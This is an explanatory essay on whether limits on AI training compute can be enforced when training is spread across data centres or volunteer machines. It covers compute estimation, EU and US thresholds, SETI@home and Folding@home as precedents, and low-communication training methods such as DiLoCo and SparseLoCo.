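# Can limits on AI training compute be enforced when training can be spread over volunteers and clouds?

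## Training compute and the rules that refer to it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. Totals for large models are written in scientific notation, in which 1e25 FLOP means a one followed by 25 zeros. Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have used training compute to identify models that should face special rules, and several proposals would use it to ban the largest training runs.

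Such rules are easiest to enforce when training happens in a few very large data centres that are full of specialised chips and each draw as much electricity as a town. But developers can now train one model across several distant data centres, and some start-ups have trained models on machines on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. If that works at scale, a government enforcing a limit may have no single building to inspect and perhaps no single company to fine.

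### Counting the operations

FLOP, a total count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

There are two common ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission (2025) gives both in the annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The first works from the design of the model:

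C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes during training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. For each token, running the model forward to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 72.7 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 72.7e9 × 1.1e12 ≈ 4.8e23 FLOP.

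The formula is rough because it leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a long text to one another. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, P should count only those in use. The error is usually tolerable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8e25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06e25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6 per cent.

The second estimate works from the hardware:

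C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run uses. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of the run waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. The H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed near 1e15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that has been standard for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs 4e14 FLOP a second, or about 3.5e21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A developer needs about 2,900 H100s to reach 1e25 FLOP in that time.

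That chip count depends heavily on the assumptions. At 20 per cent utilisation the developer needs about 5,800 chips, and at 60 per cent about 1,900. A developer who trains for a full year at 40 per cent needs only about 800. Using 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the peak speed, and the Commission's guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer who trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation would reach the legal threshold with about half the chips.

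Only someone who knows the model's design and training data can use the first formula. The second uses facts about the machines, which a data-centre operator or cloud company already has, so it better suits an outsider who wants to check a developer's claim. When a run is spread over many owners, however, the total is the sum of the compute each one supplied, and each can vouch only for their own part.

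Which compute counts towards the total is both a legal and a technical question. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning after the main run and for generating synthetic training text that is not public, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30 per cent.

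Under EU rules, if a developer makes a model by averaging or merging the weights (parameters) of several models, the compute that went into all the combined weights counts. Several methods for training across distant sites work this way, with each site training its own copy and the copies merging at intervals. Splitting a run into pieces therefore doesn't reduce the compute that counts, though it can make the run harder to detect. Erben and colleagues had suggested counting only the biggest component in a related case, where a large model is assembled from several existing ones, but they conceded that a developer could use this to hide FLOP.

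### Why regulators settled on compute

Regulators can try to control a technology through its inputs, and the three main technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that four properties make compute much easier to govern than data or algorithms.

Compute is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with a heavy power supply, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute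 is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that most AI training uses.

Of these properties, detectability suffers most when a training run is spread out, because no single site need look unusual. Excludability is weakened too. Each machine's owner can still refuse to take part, but the owners in a volunteer project have already agreed to. The chips and their speeds remain as easy to count as before. The supply chain also remains concentrated, at least for data-centre chips, although a volunteer project might also use graphics cards in home computers. Sastry and colleagues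 recommend that compute governance leave small-scale computing alone, mainly to protect privacy, which is sensible as long as small machines cannot be combined to do the work of a large one.

Most product law regulates sale and use. Sastry and colleagues justify regulating AI training on the grounds that a finished model is too easy to copy. Running a single copy takes little compute, thieves can steal the weights, and a developer can post them online, after which no authority can find every user. Training is still a large enough activity for authorities to notice.

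However, compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what worries people. Erben and colleagues think the link between the two has weakened, as developers get more out of methods that use compute while the model is answering a question rather than during training. Better training methods also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concludes that a threshold should work as a filter, an easy first test that helps a regulator decide what to examine more closely. Some errors in both directions are acceptable in a filter, but much less so in an outright ban at a fixed number.

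### Thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, while a compute cap is an amount above which training is forbidden. People confuse the two in public debate, but nearly all the enacted laws that refer to training compute set thresholds.

The EU's AI Act has the lowest thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 1e23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 1e25 FLOP, Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The 1e25 threshold still stood in the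 consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can change it, and can also designate a model that falls below it if the model's capabilities or impact warrant it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by investigating providers, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. That restriction is the closest the Act comes to a ban, but it applies to selling a model in Europe and does not stop anyone from training one.

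California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The enacted text (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 1e26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, must publish a transparency report when releasing it and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and provide regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A volunteer collective that managed to train a frontier model would presumably earn far less than that and have to meet only the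 basic requirements. The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered, which suggests the legislature saw that verification might be difficult.

New York has followed with its own law for frontier models, the RAISE Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

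The United States had a federal compute threshold from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above a set amount of compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), it also required cloud providers to report any cluster (a group of chips joined by fast links and used as one machine) that exceeded 1e20 operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, a size that no installation reached until xAI's in Memphis in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. Because this rule included a minimum network speed, the same 100,000 chips joined by household internet lines would have fallen outside it.

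All these rules have relied on developers and cloud companies to report honestly. Ansari compared the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to check a reported figure or find an unreported run.

### Caps, and the calls of 2026 to slow down

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 forbids anyone to train a model above a given amount of compute, and in Ansari's survey, from April 2026, caps appear only in proposals. One of these, a "Global Compute Pause Button", would build limits into the chips themselves, which would halt once they had performed a set number of operations. Another proposal is for an international agreement that would ban training above 1e24 FLOP. Set beside the existing thresholds, with the hardware that each amount implies, that is a strict figure:

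| Training compute | Rule or proposal | H100s needed for 100 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP | EU: general-purpose model | about 29 |
| 1e24 FLOP | Proposed international ban | about 290 |
| 1e25 FLOP | EU: presumed systemic risk | about 2,900 |
| 1e26 FLOP | California: frontier model | about 29,000 |

Hiding 29,000 data-centre chips is much harder than hiding 290. A lower cap means an inspector has more buildings and owners to check, and makes it more plausible that a scattered group could assemble enough hardware to exceed the cap. On the same assumptions, training the model with 72.7 billion parameters from the example above would need about 140 H100s. That is about half of what the proposed ban would allow, so the training would be legal even under the ban.

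Caps on training compute have moved closer to mainstream politics in 2026 because people inside the AI industry have begun to ask for slower progress. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants outside evaluators and an antitrust exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) summarises his plan in three steps: evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

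None of those steps specifies an amount of compute. But rivals that agree to slow down need a measure of speed they can check on each other, and training compute is the obvious candidate, for the reasons Sastry and colleagues give. The US government has declined to slow AI development. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that President Trump made this vow on 29 September. A cap therefore lacks the support of the government with the most direct authority over Anthropic and its American competitors, so for now, whether anyone could enforce one is a question about a future agreement.

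### Distributed and decentralised training

Spread-out training can mean two different things, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates conflate them. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several sites it controls. In decentralised training, the machines belong to many independent owners and are connected over the internet.

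Large companies distribute their training because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. The biggest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and the forecasts that Kryś and colleagues cite reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. The people behind decentralised projects mostly want a community to be able to build and own models that compete with those of the large companies.

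The distributed case is the milder one for a regulator. A company that trains in four states still has a head office, a bank account and customers, and it owes the same duties under SB 53 or the AI Act as if it had used one building. But the run is harder for an outsider to spot, which matters if the company has decided to cheat. Kryś and colleagues warn of "structuring", in which a developer divides a run into parts that each stay below a reporting limit and places them with different cloud providers. Each provider sees only a modest customer, so the providers would have to share information about whom they serve and where the data goes to identify the whole run.

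When training is decentralised, it may be unclear who the law applies to. SB 53 places its duties on "a person" who has trained a frontier model or initiated the training, and the AI Act places them on a provider who puts a model on the market. Thousands of strangers who each lend a machine fit neither description well. In practice, runs have usually had an organiser whom regulators could contact. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have organised the best-known ones, and Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project had yet fully eliminated central coordination, though some said they intended to. Kryś and colleagues also expect large companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that works for volunteers and use it on far more chips.

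To enforce a limit on any of these groups, an authority first has to know who holds the chips. For a cap at 1e26 FLOP, that might mean a list of a few dozen companies; at 1e24, the list would have to include anyone who owns or can pool a few hundred H100s. The authority then has to know what the chips are doing, because owning them is legal and they are also used to serve finished models and run scientific simulations. Finally, it has to be able to act on a violation. It can fine a company, bar it from a market or have a cloud provider cut it off. A network of peers is harder to act against because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, it can reorganise itself when a machine drops out, carry on training and take in a replacement.

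## The volunteer projects SETI@home and Folding@home as precedents

Strangers pooled their computers over the internet for about twenty years before anyone trained a sizeable AI model that way. In volunteer computing, owners of ordinary computers let a research project use their machines' spare time. The two best-known projects are SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and Folding@home, which simulates how protein molecules fold and move. In spring 2020 Folding@home was, by its own estimate, faster than any supercomputer, so people often use it to estimate how large a volunteer training run could get.

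### How volunteer computing works

A volunteer installs a program that downloads a job from the project's server, runs it in the background, sends back the result and repeats. The scientists' main task is to divide their problem into jobs, called work units, that a home computer can finish on its own.

The University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home in May 1999 and took most of its data from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. As Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SETI@home*, a program at Berkeley divided each recorded signal into 256 narrow frequency bands and cut each band into stretches of 107 seconds. Successive stretches overlapped by about 20 seconds, so that a signal of typical length always fell entirely within at least one of them. Each stretch became a work unit of about half a megabyte. On Windows computers, the median analysis took over two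 hours on the main processor, or about nine minutes with the most common graphics-card version. No computer needed results from any other, and Berkeley looked for patterns across the results afterwards.

Volunteers' results can be wrong because their hardware overheats, the software has bugs, or someone wants credit for work their machine never did. The server therefore sent each unit of work to two computers and accepted the result only if they agreed. If they didn't, it sent the unit to a third, and so on. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the server allowed some tolerance, such as 1 per cent for signal power. Doing everything twice halved the useful computing power. The project later checked computers with a good record only occasionally, at random, which reduced the loss to a few per cent.

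In 2005 SETI@home moved to BOINC, general-purpose software that David Anderson's team at Berkeley had built so that any research group could run a volunteer project. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) counted about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices with a combined average speed of 93 petaFLOP/s, or 9.3e16 FLOP/s. The low price attracted scientists, since volunteers paid for the machines and the electricity. Running a typical project cost scientists about $100,000 a year, while Anderson estimated that renting 1 petaFLOP/s from Amazon, roughly what each of the larger projects had, would cost $42 million.

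### Who took part, and why they left

Membership totals greatly overstate active participation in these projects. When SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020, it had about 1.8 million registered users, of whom about 91,000, or one in twenty, were active. Folding@home (2010) listed 5.7 million machines in its November statistics, of which 449,000 were active. About a million PlayStation 3 consoles had joined by then, but fewer than 3 per cent of them were still active.

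SETI@home recruited best at the start, when news media around the world covered its launch for about a year and participation peaked at about one million active volunteers. Participation then declined as the coverage faded. Korpela and colleagues count 350,000 active computers in 2006 and 140,000 in 2020. People joined out of interest in the science, but also for competition and company. The project published leader boards and let volunteers form teams, and some people bought computers with several graphics cards just to move up the rankings.

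Anderson says BOINC as a whole has shrunk from about a million volunteers to about 200,000, most of them middle-aged men who work in IT. He blames the lack of media attention and the confusing number of separate projects, whose volunteers seldom switch to a new one. *Web-based volunteer distributed computing for handling time-critical urgent workloads* (2022) adds that people may no longer like having to download and install software. Intel, HTC and Samsung each promoted their own versions of the BOINC program, but this brought no significant lasting increase in volunteers.

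SETI@home lost volunteers, but its speed still rose from about 100 teraFLOP/s in 2006 to 600 teraFLOP/s in 2020, largely because of graphics cards. The project performed about 6e23 operations over its life, which is more than the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model and a little over half of the proposed 1e24 cap. But this took two decades, and about 170 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform as many operations in 100 days.

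Anderson also estimated how much computing power volunteers could supply if more people knew about volunteer computing. There were over 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops, and studies suggested that 5 to 10 per cent of people who hear of volunteer computing take part. He put the potential at hundreds of exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 1e18 FLOP/s), over a thousand times what BOINC's volunteers were supplying. People already owned the hardware, but the projects couldn't persuade enough of them to lend it.

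### The Folding@home surge of 2020

Folding@home started in October 2000 and attracted more than 40,000 participants in roughly its first year, according to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009). At the start of 2020 it had about 30,000 active devices. It then began studying the coronavirus's proteins, when many people felt helpless and wanted to do something about the pandemic. In less than three months it grew to over a million devices (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*).

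So many people joined Folding@home that it ran short of work units to send them, as Alcorn reported in *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus*. Some of the new capacity came from institutions. PIC, a scientific data centre near Barcelona, lent its machines, according to IFAE's *PIC’s computing resources at the service of COVID-19 research* (2020).

The reported speed rose just as fast. TweakTown gave it as 470 petaFLOP/s one week and over 1 exaFLOP/s the next. On 26 March, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) put it at 1.5 exaFLOP/s. By 12 April it had reached about 2.43 exaFLOP/s (2.43e18 FLOP/s).

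Those speeds are estimates. The project's website counted every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days and multiplied by an assumed speed for each type of hardware. One volunteer pointed out in the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)* that this count includes machines that run for only part of the day, machines that have dropped out and probably some that appear twice. The method overcounts most during a surge, because a machine that runs the program for one evening stays in the total for 50 days. Zimmerman and colleagues, most of them Folding@home's own scientists, used a three-day window instead and found a peak of 1.01 exaFLOP/s, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores.

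The peak did not last, but it is hard to establish exactly how long it went on. Later in the forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!*, a user complained that the total had dropped below 1.6 exaFLOP/s, "a full exaflop under the peak".

Folding@home still runs, now from the University of Pennsylvania, and released a new version of its software in July 2026, but it seems to be far smaller than it once was. *We Are Everything*, from the unofficial tracker LAR.SYSTEMS, showed 9,361 active participants in spring 2026, although its table may well miss many people. A few enthusiasts with powerful machines probably now do much of the computing, since a team with about 40 active members ranked sixth or seventh in the project for daily output in January, according to the forum thread *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026). GPUGRID, a BOINC project that relies on graphics cards, had about 1,750 active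 computers, according to its *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026).

### Converting the peak into training compute

A network that held 2.43e18 FLOP/s for 100 days would perform about 2.1e25 operations, roughly twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, includes this calculation and compares the result to the compute used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3. The calculation uses the website's figure without correcting it, and most of the corrections it needs would lower the result.

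The three-day count is the better starting point, and it lowers the total to 8.7e24. The unit is also a problem, because Folding@home's headline figures are in "x86-equivalent" operations, which express a graphics card's work as the number of operations an ordinary processor would need to do the same job. Zimmerman and colleagues assume 3.53 teraFLOP/s per GPU in that unit, but only 1.67 teraFLOP/s in native operations, the ones the card actually performs. With the lower value, their device counts imply a peak of about 5.3e17 FLOP/s. A volunteer's reading of the statistics page, in the forum thread *F@H OS Stats*, has nearly the same ratio, with 958 petaFLOP/s in x86-equivalent operations and 474 in native ones. The native figure is close to the 470 petaFLOP/s that TweakTown reported, so part of that week's doubling may have been a change of unit.

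Utilisation of 40 per cent would then cut the total to 1.8e24. This correction is debatable, because the 1.67 teraFLOP/s figure is only a third of what Zimmerman and colleagues say a 2014 graphics card can achieve, so it may already allow for incomplete utilisation. The network also would not have stayed at its peak speed for 100 days. If it had averaged half that speed, which is a guess, the total would halve.

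| Basis of the estimate | Speed (FLOP/s) | Total over 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Website's peak, machines active within 50 days | 2.43e18 | 2.1e25 |
| Machines active within 3 days | 1.01e18 | 8.7e24 |
| The same machines, native operations | 5.3e17 | 4.6e24 |
| At 40% utilisation | 2.1e17 | 1.8e24 |
| With average speed at half the peak | 1.1e17 | 9e23 |

Lower-precision arithmetic, by contrast, would raise the estimate. Simulations of molecules generally need 32-bit arithmetic or better, while AI developers train with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which many newer chips process much faster. NVIDIA's *Virus War Goes Viral* gives an extreme example. The Summit supercomputer scored 148.6 petaFLOP/s on a standard high-precision test and 3.3 exaFLOP/s on AI tasks, a factor of 22. Home graphics cards gain less, and many of those in use in 2020 were too old to have the necessary circuits.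 If the average gain were three- to fivefold, the bottom row would rise to between about 3e24 and 5e24 FLOP. The EU's rules would count those operations in full.

The largest volunteer surge on record probably supplied a few times 1e24 FLOP, though this estimate could be off by a factor of several. A network of that size could exceed the proposed 1e24 cap, but would probably stay below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and would fall far short of California's 1e26. These comparisons assume that the volunteers' machines could have worked together on a single model, which they could not do in 2020.

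### Why training is harder to share out

Volunteer projects choose problems that are easy to divide into independent pieces. Folding@home's machines contacted its servers only at the start and end of a work unit, which took from tens of minutes to a few days. In AI training, by contrast, each step begins with the weights that the previous step produced. Machines that share the work also have to merge their changes into one model before continuing.

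DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates in training. Epoch AI calculates that for a model like this, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending and receiving the changes for one update would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. Developers have since found ways to exchange far less data. SETI@home never needed such methods because each half-megabyte work unit kept a computer busy for minutes or hours.

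Even in the coronavirus project, the scientists didn't rely on volunteers for all the work in which one step depended on another. To see how the virus's spike protein opens, which it rarely does, Zimmerman and colleagues ran short simulations on Microsoft's cloud in rounds of 22, using the results of each round to choose the starting points for the next. They then sent volunteers a much larger batch of simulations, which started from the shapes they had found and did not depend on one another. BOINC would have struggled with the first stage too. Anderson writes that it has no direct support for jobs that depend on each other and isn't designed to finish a given job quickly.

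Memory is another obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the earlier example's 72.7 billion parameters take up about 145 gigabytes, and training requires several times that because it stores other values too. NumberFields@home's *Top computers*, a ranking of one BOINC project's most productive machines, includes graphics cards with about 12 and 16 gigabytes. A similar list from the University of Washington (2026) includes one with 24. These machines belong to enthusiasts, and the average volunteer presumably has less memory. A model of that size therefore has to be split across many machines, which must exchange data within every training step as well as between steps.

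Mistakes and dropouts also matter more in a training run than they did in SETI@home. If a SETI@home volunteer switched off a computer halfway through a unit, the server could give the unit to someone else a week later, and an undetected error spoiled only that unit. A training run has to wait for a machine that drops out or carry on without it. An error merged into the model affects every later step, so someone has to catch it almost immediately.

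Some parts of AI development break into independent jobs, such as generating trial answers for a model to learn from, and newer projects on volunteers' machines take advantage of this. SETI@home and Folding@home are much better precedents for those jobs than for work that can't be split this way.

### The projects had nothing to hide

Both projects had the support of their government. SETI@home's funders included the US National Science Foundation and the state of California, and Intel and NVIDIA donated equipment, according to the acknowledgements of its second paper, also titled *SETI@home* (2025). Folding@home thanked the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health for their funding in *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*

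Both also depended on servers that anyone could find. BOINC identifies each project by its web address, and the server must be reachable from the public internet. SETI@home's roughly 20 servers ended up in a building on the Berkeley campus, so a government could have stopped the project by ordering the university to shut them down. The team itself ended the distributed work in March 2020, because further processing brought diminishing returns and it wanted to analyse the results it had. Volunteers still had more than 140,000 active computers, but they could not continue the project's work without new work units from Berkeley.

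The volunteers would have been harder to identify. BOINC treats their computers as anonymous, and Zimmerman and colleagues mention measures to protect anonymity on Folding@home. But they also published a world map with a dot for every IP address that had contributed, so the servers evidently had some record of the machines' locations. An authority that seized such a server might get a useful list of participants.

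A banned project would also find it much harder to recruit. News coverage attracted SETI@home's first million volunteers, and people joined Folding@home to help fight a pandemic. The organisers of an illegal training run could hardly advertise as widely, and people who were happy to lend a computer to medical research might not risk a fine to help train a stranger's AI model. Payment might attract others. Neither project provides evidence of how many people would join a banned one, paid or unpaid, because taking part in both was legal.

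## Experiments on training over slow connections

SETI@home and Folding@home avoided the problem of slow connections by choosing work that machines could do separately. Developers who train one model on distant machines have had to make the machines communicate less. The best methods now exchange hundreds or thousands of times less data than ordinary training, and tests on small and medium-sized models show little or no loss of quality. Google, which has its own distant data centres to connect, has published much of the research, and start-ups have extended it for use over the internet.

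### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary data-parallel training, several replicas (full copies of the model) each work on a different share of the data. At every step, each replica calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's errors. The replicas then average their gradients and make the same change to their weights, so they stay identical. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so the replicas have to exchange a list as large as the model at every step, often hundreds of thousands of times.

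This is the reason for Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years for training DeepSeek-V3 over 60-megabit home connections. Dividing the 14.8 trillion training tokens into batches of 63 million gives the 235,000 steps, and in each one a machine has to send one gradient and receive another, at 32 bits per number:

2 × 671e9 × 32 bits ÷ 60e6 bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 days

235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 5,300 years

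Many homes download faster than they upload, but even instant downloads would only halve the total transfer time. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the same connection would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

Ordinary training also strains the links between data centres. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and found that its chips would need a link of about 324 gigabits per second to spend even half their time computing. That is over 5,000 times the speed of the home connection.

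### Exchanging less often: DiLoCo

The best-known remedy is to let each replica train alone for a while before it communicates. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this idea to language models from federated learning, a family of methods for training on data that stays on many separate devices. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Training proceeds in rounds:

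1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, W.
2. Replica i trains alone on its own data for H steps, using a standard method called AdamW, and ends with its own weights, Wᵢ.
3. It subtracts the new weights from the old ones. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ.
4. The k replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. They use the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

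In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are:

Δᵢ = W − Wᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k

M ← β × M + Δ

W ← W − α × (Δ + β × M)

Suppose two replicas share a weight that starts at 0.50. After each trains alone for 500 steps, one has moved it to 0.46 and the other to 0.42. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.04 and 0.08, which average 0.06, so simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.44. DiLoCo also adds momentum, M, a running record of earlier rounds that pushes the weight further if it has been moving in the same direction. The constant β controls how long the record lasts, and α controls the size of the update. Douillard and colleagues got poor results when they simply averaged the replicas without momentum.

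The main DiLoCo experiment used eight replicas of a small language model, with 150 million parameters, that communicated every 500 steps. The researchers first trained the model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then ran 128 rounds of DiLoCo. They measured the result by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction equally uncertain.

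| Training method | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch, exchange at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight replicas, DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

For the same compute and time, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary data-parallel training while communicating 500 times less often. It also worked when the replicas trained on data about different subjects. Starting from random weights rather than a partly trained model raised perplexity by only about 0.1. Communicating every 1,000 local steps instead of every 50 cut traffic to a twentieth and raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

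Adding replicas helped much less than adding steps. When the team went from 8 replicas to 64, each still doing the same number of steps, total compute rose eightfold but perplexity barely fell, from 15.02 to 14.96. Giving a single replica eight times as many steps had lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 14.72. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a small model that has already seen so much text has less left to gain.

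Each DiLoCo exchange is also as large as before. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, communicating every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about 11.

### Exchanging less data each time

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronised the fragments at different times. With two fragments, each exchanged every 100 steps, replicas might exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. This spreads the traffic more evenly over time. Replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it when it arrives. To make the messages smaller still, the team rounded each number in the pseudo-gradient to 4 bits and found no sign of harm.

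A test of the full Streaming DiLoCo method used two replicas of a 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, about 400 times less. Both models ended with the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Over a 1-gigabit link, ordinary training would take an estimated 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo under nine.

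In the team's simulations, models with 1 to 100 billion parameters needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time. Even 1 gigabit per second is fast for a home connection, and the range is roughly 20 to 80 times the upload speed in the DeepSeek-V3 example. The required speed barely rose with model size, because a larger model spends longer on each step, which leaves more time for the exchange.

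To get much below 4 bits per parameter, replicas have to leave most of the numbers out. Douillard and colleagues tried this and found that it made the model significantly worse. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found a way to do it. In their method, SparseLoCo, each replica keeps a store, e, of changes it has not yet sent:

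a = β × e + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(a))

e ← a − s

Each round, the store shrinks slightly because β is 0.95, and the replica adds its latest pseudo-gradient to it. Top-k selects the k largest entries in each block of 4,096, and Q rounds those to 2 bits. The replica sends the result, s, and keeps in the store whatever it left out or lost to rounding, a method called error feedback. Small changes therefore accumulate until they are large enough to send. All the replicas average what they have received and update the shared weights.

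Sarfi and colleagues still got poor results when they added error feedback and Top-k to ordinary DiLoCo, and they had to remove DiLoCo's shared momentum as well. They attribute this to error feedback's store, which already carries changes forward from earlier rounds, much as momentum does. To support this explanation, they gave each replica its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every exchange, as error feedback does. The loss was 2.761, almost identical to DiLoCo's 2.760, whereas DiLoCo without any momentum had a loss of 2.868.

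The main comparison used a 512-million-parameter model, eight replicas and 15 local steps. The second-to-last column shows the size of each message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Size of each message | Exchanges | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of entries | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
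| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of entries | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

In the third row, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training with about 900 times less traffic. The fourth row shows that replicas can leave out only so much before quality suffers. The July 2026 version extends the experiments to 2 billion parameters and 32 replicas.

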